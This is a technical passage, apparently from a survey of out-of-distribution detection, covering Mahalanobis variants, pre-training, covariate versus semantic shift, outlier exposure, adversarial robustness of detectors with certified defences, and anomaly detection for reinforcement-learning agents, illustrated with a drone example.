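The plain Mahalanobis score did worst in both columns. To find out why, Ren, Fort and colleagues (*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, 2021) split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images were unusually distant in the 120 directions where the features varied most, but about as distant as CIFAR-100 images in the remaining directions.

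Those remaining directions add noise to the total. Suppose there are 500 of them, each contributing the square of a standard Gaussian variable. Their sum averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32. If a new object raises the contribution of one informative direction from 1 to 16, the change is only half a standard deviation of the noise. The relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of the noise by subtracting a second distance:

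$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k \big[\text{MD}_k(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\big]$$

MD*_k* is the squared distance to class *k*, and MD₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian that describes all the training data regardless of class. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and their terms cancel. MD₀ subtracts less in directions that separate the classes, because the overall Gaussian is much wider there. This is the likelihood ratio again, with MD₀ as the background model.

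With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as the shifted data, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the softmax baseline of 0.801. On bacterial DNA, it raised the AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690. The subtraction could in principle cause the detector to miss a far input that is unusual only in the directions all classes share, but the ImageNet results above show a gain on far images too.

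The benefit mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model on CIFAR-100. The plain distance scored 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931, perhaps because fine-tuning had already removed the uninformative features. Later work changes other parts of the formula. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that rescaling the features consistently improved detection across 44 models. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the spread of an image's distances to the different classes, because the distance to the nearest class misses some of the pattern.

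### How pre-training helped

Better features have improved the detection of near shifts more than better scoring formulas have. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and tested how well it could detect CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of 0.85, and even the softmax score reached 0.92. The researchers also scored about 0.96 when they tried the task themselves, although they had to remember only CIFAR-10's ten classes.

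Pre-training alone doesn't guarantee good detection. A smaller network of an older design, pre-trained on the same collection, reached only 0.82. Labels also mattered, since a transformer pre-trained on the images without labels reached 0.89, while one pre-trained with labels reached 0.93, even though the two classified CIFAR-100 about equally well.

Like other networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the transformer had probably already seen the CIFAR-10 classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) needed more pictures of those ten classes for *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and found five matching categories for each in the full ImageNet collection.

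### Do detectors respond to meaning or to appearance?

To separate the two kinds of shift, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The images all come from the larger ImageNet collection, so they look much like the training photographs. The researchers removed classes that overlap in meaning, such as frozen dessert and ice cream, or that people can't tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

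They then compared these new classes with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and with paintings, cartoons and sketches of known classes. A detector of new classes should rank the new classes as less familiar in every comparison. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks.

| Score | New classes vs ordinary photographs | New classes vs artistic renditions | New classes vs sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
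| Softmax | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

No score in the study beat softmax by as much as one point on ordinary photographs. On an earlier test set whose images came from a different source, ViM led softmax by 4.3 points, so much of that lead probably came from differences in appearance. Every value in the other two columns is below 0.5, so a sketch of a known object was usually rated less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. Flagging some of these sketches could still be useful, since classifiers often get sketches wrong.

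A small change in appearance can make an image seem much less familiar to a detector, even when the classifier still recognizes the object. The detector ViM ranked a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in on the photograph, ViM ranked it above only 62% of them, although the classifier still named it correctly with 98% confidence.

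They also applied the scores to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the scores should not rate any image as more familiar than another. The scores detected new classes no better than chance, as expected, but they rated blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of the response to blur and noise therefore has nothing to do with the training data. For the drone, a smeared lens may trigger an alarm far more reliably than a new kind of obstacle in clear view.

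### When a change of appearance should pass

An alarm at dusk is a false alarm if the policy should work at dusk. Yang, Zhou and Liu call a test "full-spectrum" when it mixes covariate-shifted images of known classes with unshifted ones and requires the detector to accept both. In one of their tests, a system trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but reject bone X-rays and CT scans. In another, a network trained on handwritten digits should accept house numbers, which are the standard example of OOD data in other tests, and reject letters and clothing. The energy score failed the digit test, rating nearly everything as familiar.

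Their remedy subtracts style from the features, much as other corrections subtract a background:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(h) - \log p(h_{\text{style}})$$

A higher value means a more familiar input. The style features *h*_style are the means and standard deviations of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect contrast, colour and texture. The formula assumes that style and meaning vary independently, which would be false for a drone that had seen landing pads only in bright sunshine.

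Zhang, Yang and colleagues found full-spectrum testing a significant challenge for every method they tried. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this kind of test, and reports that a version of ASH did best among the feature-adjusting methods it compared. But researchers still disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shifts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to detect them as well as semantic shifts, so it counts as successes some alarms that a full-spectrum test counts as errors.

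### Outlier exposure and its cost

Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of unfamiliar data, with instructions to be unsure about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

The first term is the standard classification loss *ℓ* on familiar data. In the second term, *u* assigns every known class the same probability, and *α* sets the weight of the outliers. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* comparison, training with outliers raised the near AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948 for CIFAR-10, though some of the test images came from different categories of the same parent collection as the training outliers. With 200 ImageNet classes, the near AUROC rose only from 0.833 to 0.848, and the far AUROC fell slightly.

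Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of the known classes under covariate shift. It also did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. If the drone's engineers used pictures of dusk and snow as outliers, they would be training the policy to be uncertain about which manoeuvre to make in conditions it might otherwise have handled.

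A version that takes less compute leaves the main network unchanged, which avoids damaging the original classifier. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the transformer's embeddings, with a few known outliers as extra classes. Training on one image per outlier class raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.96 to 0.987, and ten images raised it to 0.995. However, the test used the same outlier classes as the training, so these results are weak evidence that the method can detect other kinds of outlier.

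These results stem from a conflict between detecting a shift and generalising across it. Engineers design networks and alter training images so that lighting, position and noise have little effect on the output. If they succeeded completely, a scene would produce the same features at dusk as at noon, and no score based on those features could tell the two apart. Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's predictions to signal covariate shift works against good design.

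The conflict is much weaker for semantic shift. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* tests, AugMix, a training method that mixes distorted copies of each image, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822. New objects may be easier to detect when the network is less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Engineers who also want to detect failing light could monitor image quality with a separate detector, without making the policy more sensitive to it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for identifying the type of shift because risks and remedies differ. For example, if the image is noisy, it may be better to filter it than to land.

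### What counts as unseen for a vision-language model?

CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images, places images and phrases in a common embedding space, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a list of class names, without further training. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan gave it CIFAR-100's class names as familiar and CIFAR-10's as unfamiliar, and scored each image by the total probability it assigned to the familiar names. The AUROC was 0.948 on this near pair and 0.996 with house numbers as the unfamiliar data. CLIP had not been trained on images from either dataset's official task, but the detector was given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which the drone's engineers would have to guess.

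With a model like CLIP, an input is unfamiliar in practice if it doesn't belong on the user's list. A kangaroo is OOD for a list of street objects even if the model recognises kangaroos. "Unseen" can hardly mean absent from pre-training, because CLIP was probably trained on captioned pictures of almost everything in these tests, and few users can search its training data to check. Lu and colleagues discuss large pre-trained models in their own category, partly because the definition of OOD is changing with them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) likewise urges researchers to keep track of which problem they are solving.

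Some recent work keeps the older definition, under which a detector should reject new classes but accept familiar ones in a new style. *COOkeD*, which combines CLIP with other classifiers, is one example. *OODBench* (2026) instead tests large vision-language models on common categories in unusual conditions, and finds important weaknesses. A model that usually recognises bicycles can still fail to recognise one in an unusual setting.

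When a drone's policy is built on a vision-language model, the model may be able to name a construction crane even though the policy never trained on a flight near one. To detect this shift, engineers need to compare the drone's current view with the flights used to train the policy, because the model's pre-training images came with captions but no steering commands.

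## Why are networks confident far from their training data, and can detectors withstand deliberate deception?

Near shifts are hard to detect because they resemble the training data, but scores based on a network's confidence often miss inputs that look nothing like it too. A standard network can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data, and a slight, deliberate change can make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

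### Why confidence grows with distance

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this structure leads to extreme confidence.

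Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one can't come back to it, and there are only finitely many. Beyond some distance, the ray therefore stays in a single region, where the logits are:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

Because the weights *v_k* and constants *a_k* no longer change, the logit with the steepest slope exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

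Suppose two classes have logits 2*a* and *a*, and *a* grows as the input becomes less typical. The top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), which rises from 0.73 at *a* = 1 to 0.99995 at *a* = 10. With a softmax temperature of 10, it still reaches 0.99995, but at *a* = 100. The energy score fails in the same way, because the energy falls from −2.3 at *a* = 1 to −20 at *a* = 10, and low energy is treated as a sign that the input is familiar.

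The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It covers "almost any" ray because two classes tie for the steepest slope in a few directions. It doesn't cover transformers, whose attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear, and it doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes extreme. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

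Overconfidence far from the training data can still affect images in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, but when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the valid range, over 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

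The theorem is most relevant to the drone if its policy reads numbers from sensors. If a fault makes the altimeter report millimetres instead of metres, one input becomes a thousand times larger, and the policy may give one manoeuvre a probability near 1. Checking that each reading is within its usual range would catch this fault.

Some feature-based scores are also safer far from the training data. Features change linearly along the outer part of a ray too, so the Mahalanobis distance normally keeps growing. The nearest-neighbour score protects less because it scales all feature vectors to length one, which discards their magnitude.

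### A classifier that loses confidence with distance

Older classifiers called radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Each of their logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Every bump is close to zero far from all the examples, so the logits there are nearly equal and no class gets a high probability.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, get the same behaviour from a modern network by combining it with two density models, one for familiar data and one for unfamiliar data:

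$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here *p(y|x, in)* is the ordinary classifier's answer, *K* is the number of classes and *λ* is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The resulting prediction is almost the same as the classifier's answer where the familiar density is much larger, and gives every class a probability close to 1/*K* where the unfamiliar density is much larger.

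Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, which describe images less well than flows or VAEs do but are easy to control far from the data. The proof requires every Gaussian in the unfamiliar mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the familiar one, so that the familiar density falls faster with distance. Suppose there are ten classes and both densities are one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar density and 2 for the unfamiliar one. Even if the classifier is completely certain, the combined confidence is at most 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 at a distance of 2 and 0.104 at a distance of 4. A confidence of 0.1 would mean no preference among the classes.

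Meinke and Hein prove that for any small *ε* there is a distance from the training data, computable from the mixtures, beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + *ε*)/*K*. Their method raised the error rate slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%.

The guarantee depends on the distance measure, which in the experiments is a Mahalanobis distance between pixel values. It also gives no useful bound for unfamiliar images close to the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*). The formula changes the confidence but not which class ranks first, so a drone that always flies the top-ranked manoeuvre would behave exactly as before. The guarantee is therefore useful only if low confidence triggers a fallback.

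Meinke and Hein can also bound the confidence over a neighbourhood of an input. They took 200 images of random noise and, around each, found a neighbourhood in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence provably never exceeds 11%. They then searched the same neighbourhoods for images that would fool other detectors. Against the softmax score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and a network trained with outlier exposure, every search found an image that scored as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 photograph. Most of these detectors had easily recognised the original noise as unfamiliar.

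### Inputs altered to deceive the detector

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to cause an error. The change may make an OOD input look familiar, so that the drone flies on when it should stop, or make a familiar input look OOD, so that the drone lands for no reason. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that leading detectors could fail catastrophically in both ways, and proposed a defence called ALOE, which trains the network on altered images of both kinds.

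Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested ALOE and many other detectors more severely in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

| Detector | Nothing altered | Familiar images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
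|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best in the study on unaltered images, but when both groups of images were altered, it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. ALOE did better in that test, though still worse than chance, and its ordinary performance was considerably lower.

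ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, starts with a network already trained to resist small changes, then trains a second network on its features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar examples include features of real images and artificial features from a generator. ATD is far more robust than the other detectors, but when both familiar and unfamiliar images are altered, it still ranks about three in ten pairs of them wrongly.

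These figures are for an opponent who knows the detector in full. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD on images altered to fool seven other detectors, its AUROC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928, even when both groups were altered. Keeping the drone's network secret may therefore help, but they ran this test only on ATD.

How robust a detector appears depends on whether the test images were altered to fool the classifier or the detector. An earlier defence had looked robust because its developers tested it with images altered to fool the classifier. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 on those images but only 0.544 on images altered to fool the detector itself.

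Researchers disagree about whether a detector is wrong to raise an alarm on an altered familiar image. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, argue that some alterations look like ordinary camera noise, but others are so atypical that the image should arguably count as OOD. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises detectors that treat adversarial images as OOD. For a policy, model scope offers a way to decide. The alarm is useful if the alteration would also make the drone steer wrongly, and otherwise it is a false alarm.

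### What certified detectors guarantee

A test shows only how a detector responds to the alterations somebody tried. Meinke and colleagues retested two published defences with better-adapted methods and found them much less robust than their developers reported. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a mathematical bound that holds for every alteration up to a stated size.

Bitterwolf and colleagues obtain the bound by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes max(0, *u* − 2*v*), and the allowed alterations let *u* range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *v* from 0.1 to 0.3. Then *u* − 2*v* lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper bound on the network's confidence. The bound can be far too high, because the extremes of different units may never occur together. Their training method,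 GOOD, therefore lowers the bound on example outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, it guarantees that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% under any allowed alteration. A classifier trained with outlier exposure alone also had low confidence on the original photograph, but it had high confidence on an altered version.

To measure such guarantees over a whole dataset, researchers compute a lower bound on the AUROC when every OOD image has its most misleading alteration:

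$$P\Big(\min_{\lVert x' - x_{\text{out}} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} s(x') > s(x_{\text{in}})\Big)$$

The condition under the minimum means no colour value changes by more than *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The familiar images stay unaltered, which makes this an easier test than altering both groups.

On house numbers with *ε* = 0.03, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of at least 0.973 on all four OOD datasets in the main comparison, and accuracy was slightly higher than with plain training. CIFAR-10 was much harder, even with *ε* = 0.01. When CIFAR-100 images were the OOD data, full GOOD training guaranteed an AUROC of 0.542 but reduced the ordinary AUROC from 0.843 with plain training to 0.700. Applying the bound to only the easiest 80% of the outliers raised the ordinary AUROC to 0.856 but lowered the guarantee to 0.423. GOOD was also restricted to shallower networks, with a CIFAR-10 accuracy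 of about 90%, because the intervals become too wide in deep ones.

Meinke and colleagues remove that restriction by certifying a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability *p*(in|*x*) that an input is familiar. Their method, ProoD, combines it with any classifier:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)$$

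If the certificate shows that *p*(in|*x*) can't exceed 0.2 under any allowed alteration, then with ten classes the confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the alteration makes the classifier assign probability 1 to a single class.

ProoD also fixes the problem of distant inputs. The discriminator's last features come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative, and far out along a ray each one either stays constant or grows. All the weights on these features are negative, so if any feature grows, the estimated probability that the input is familiar falls towards zero.

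With *ε* = 0.01, about a third of the change that Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed, ProoD had these results:

| Training data | OOD data | Accuracy (plain training) | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.99% (95.01%) | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.16% (77.38%) | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Aircraft | 97.25% (96.34%) | 0.998 | 0.674 |

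The certificate barely reduces ordinary performance, but its guarantee is weak. The guaranteed AUROC of 0.533 is barely better than chance, though the plain CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.003 in the same worst case. Meinke and colleagues add that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on the share of altered OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The drone's engineers would need such a bound. The certificate also covers only small changes to pixel values, and a poster on a rooftop can change part of the image by much more.

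### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly looked for protection that doesn't require retraining. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to certify detection for any network design. Their guarantee holds for changes to the input up to a given total size, instead of a given size per pixel. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post hoc detectors against adversarial inputs, and noted that most studies of such detectors neglect these attacks.

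Some recent detectors make small changes to an input to help judge whether it is familiar. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiarity scores tend to change less around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones. Its method, PRO, therefore searches near each image for the lowest score and uses that.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measure the instability directly. Their detector, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each and scores them all. From the median score *m* and the typical deviation from it, *σ*, it computes a familiarity score:

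$$S = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

The constant *S*₉₅ is the level that 95% of familiar images exceed, and *λ* is 0.05. If *S*₉₅ is 2 and two images have a median of 3, the one with a deviation of 0.01 scores 8 and the one with a deviation of 0.1 scores 3.5. Images with a median below *S*₉₅ get no bonus, because a network's confidence can also be consistently low on a very strange image.

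With CIFAR-10 as the training data, altering the OOD images by up to 8 levels reduced the AUROC to 0.038 for softmax and 0.032 for energy. The best version of PRO reached 0.196 and the best version of ROSS 0.588. When the familiar images were altered instead, PRO reached 0.541 and ROSS 0.591. On CIFAR-100, even the best version of ROSS stayed below 0.45 in both tests. More noise makes ROSS more robust but worsens its performance on unaltered images.

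Even these results may be optimistic, because in the main comparison the alterations targeted the underlying score rather than the complete ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues concede that detectors trained on adversarial examples may do better against stronger attacks.

Large pre-trained models still have this problem. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as CLIP detect unfamiliar images better than image-only methods do, but have critical vulnerabilities. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that small adversarial changes still severely reduce CLIP's classification accuracy, partly by pushing the embeddings of images and text further apart. Detectors that compare those embeddings may have the same weakness.

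## How do agents detect unfamiliar states and changed dynamics?

A worn propeller can change how each of a drone's observations follows from the last, even when every observation looks ordinary by itself. Suppose the drone's speed after each control step should equal its old speed plus a tenth of the commanded acceleration. At 5 m/s with a command of 2 m/s², the next reading should be 5.2 m/s. If the propeller delivers only 70% of the commanded acceleration, the reading is 5.14 m/s instead. The drone flew at both speeds thousands of times in training, so no score based on one reading can flag 5.14. But if prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of about 0.01 m/s, the 0.06 m/s gap between the prediction and the reading is six standard deviations.

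Detecting the fault requires scoring the whole transition, which is the state, the action and the next state (*s_t*, *a_t*, *s_{t+1}*). The action matters because the fault appears only when the drone accelerates. With a command of zero, the speed stays at 5 whether the propeller is worn or new.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two situations. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it rarely met in training. In environment-based OOD execution, the states are familiar but the transition dynamics have changed, as with a worn propeller. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, instead separate sensory anomalies, such as a dirty lens, which change only what the agent observes, from semantic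 anomalies, such as the worn propeller, which change the dynamics. "Semantic" here has little to do with new classes of object.

The earliest detectors for reinforcement learning used the policy's uncertainty. Nasvytis and colleagues credit Sedlmeier and colleagues with the first practical method, which scored a state by how uncertain the agent was about its actions for lack of data. In 2020 Sedlmeier and colleagues used the policy's entropy, −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*), as the score. Entropy is also high when several actions are equally good, a weakness it shares with the softmax score. In 2021 Danesh and Fern modeled the dynamics instead. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next several states from all the earlier ones and used its prediction error as the score.

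### Scoring the state

When a policy reads a short list of numbers, such as speed and tilt, engineers can apply a distance or density score to the state itself, without any network features. The Mahalanobis distance from the average training state is the simplest choice. Kernel density estimation drops the assumption that the states form a single Gaussian cloud, and places a small bump *K* of width *h* on each of the *n* training states:

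$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{s - s_i}{h}\right), \qquad z(s) = -\log \hat{p}(s)$$

This works poorly when the number of dimensions *d* is large, because most of the space then lies far from every bump.

Random network distillation (RND) scales better. A target network *f_t* with random, frozen weights turns each state into *m* arbitrary numbers. A predictor network *f_p* trains to reproduce those numbers on the training states, and its remaining error is the novelty score:

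$$z(s) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert f_t(s) - f_p(s) \rVert_2^2$$

The predictor learns the target's outputs only from training states, so it tends to be wrong on other states. The target is deterministic, so a high error can't come from randomness in the environment.

Random network distillation (RND) began as an exploration method that rewarded agents for reaching states with high prediction error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses this error to keep a language model's outputs close to familiar ones, but notes that researchers disagree about how well such errors detect OOD inputs. For robots with cameras, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies RND to the policy's observation embeddings rather than the raw images.

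The predictor can also match the target where it has no training data. If both networks were linear, a modest number of varied training states would let the predictor match the target everywhere, and every state would score zero, however unfamiliar. Real networks aren't linear, but *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in standard RND, which gives high scores to some regions outside the data but low scores to regions that the data cover poorly.

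*ANCHOR* (2026) uses RND to monitor agents that learn from logged data and then by acting. It averages the errors of five predictors and sets the threshold so that 5% of logged states exceed it. On a door-opening task where the agents started with a weak policy, about 95% of the states they visited early on exceeded the threshold, too many for an operator to identify which moments needed attention.

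### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the detector that most later work uses as its baseline, PEDM. It trains several networks on normal transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The detector draws *K* samples from each of the *M* networks and measures how far the closest one is from the state that actually followed:

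$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\ \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert_2^2$$

Taking the minimum allows for more than one normal outcome. If gusts push the drone left or right equally often, a move to the left counts as normal if some samples also went left.

Ensemble disagreement, a related score, measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, without comparing them to the observed outcome. It can show that training data were scarce, but it can't reveal the worn propeller, because all the networks predict 5.2 regardless of the actual speed.

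Prashant and colleagues designed one detector for both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. They trained five conditional variational autoencoders to encode and reconstruct the next state given the current one. Reconstruction should be poor for any transition that was rare in training, whether the state or the outcome is unusual. In four simulated control tasks, the detector's AUROC for changed dynamics was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM.

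Their definition of an OOD transition is broader than usual. It covers any transition whose outcome is unlikely to match the average outcome in training, so highly random transitions count as OOD even if the agent experienced them often. A drone trained in turbulent air would therefore be out of distribution whenever it flew in turbulent air.

Prashant and colleagues also state that their detector is guaranteed to catch a fraction 1 − *δ* of OOD transitions. They set the threshold at the *δ*-quantile of reconstruction errors on normal transitions, so with *δ* = 0.05, 95% of normal errors lie above it. The detector raises an alarm if all five models' errors reach the threshold. If OOD transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, a single model flags at least 95% of them, but it also flags 95% of normal transitions. Requiring five models to agree reduces both figures. If their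 errors were independent, all five would reach the threshold on 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of normal transitions, and the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%.

The researchers acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Normal data contain no faults, so they can't be used to estimate how large the errors on faults will be. They can be used to put a limit on false alarms, as conformal calibration usually does.

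### Faults that build up over time

Some faults are nearly invisible in any single transition. A smudge on a lens distorts a long series of readings in the same way, and Nasvytis and colleagues imitate this with noise that carries over from one step to the next:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose the drone's altimeter normally has independent errors of about 10 cm, so consecutive errors differ by about 14 cm. If a fault gives consecutive errors a correlation of *φ* = 0.95 but leaves their overall size unchanged, they differ by only about 3 cm. Each reading is now easier to predict from the last one, so a detector based on one-step prediction error may score the faulty altimeter as more normal than the working one, even though the drone can now fly 10 cm too low for many consecutive steps.

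Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors by switching from uncorrelated to correlated noise partway through an episode. When the observations were only noise, PEDM had an AUROC of about 0.5. Their own detector, DEXTER, reached 0.89 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.83 when it depended on the value two steps back.

DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks, the autocorrelations and the strength of different frequencies. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a normal one, so fewer splits give a higher anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores across the state variables.

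A window of ten steps is a disadvantage when faults are sudden. When the researchers added a large constant offset to the actions in Cartpole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0, and a version of it raised the alarm after about one step. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.71 and took 53 steps to raise the alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both kinds of detector together.

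Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value *x_w* is to the earlier ones:

$$k = c \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants *c* and *σ* set the scale. The readings (5, 5, 5) and (4, 6, 5) have the same mean, but the sum in the exponent is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in six of twelve tests with correlated sensor noise, tying in one, and in ten of twelve with correlated noise in the dynamics. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. DEXTER's extra statistics seem to add little on these tests, although DEEDEE needs additional episodes to tune *σ*.

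Cumulative sums, a much older method from industrial quality control, can strengthen almost any of these scores. The detector adds up how far a quantity *e_t*, such as a prediction error, exceeds its normal average *ν*:

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - \kappa)$$

The slack *κ* makes the sum drift back to zero in normal operation. If the drone's prediction error normally averages 1.0 and the slack is 0.2, a worn propeller that raises the average to 1.5 adds 0.3 per step. After 50 steps the sum is about 15, even if no single error was unusual. An isolated error of 4 adds only 2.8, and the sum returns to zero over the normal steps that follow. Nasvytis and colleagues apply this rule, without the slack, to DEXTER's scores, and set the threshold so that 1% of normal episodes cause an alarm. A false-alarm rate per episode is easier for an operator to interpret than a rate per step.

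### Easy and hard faults

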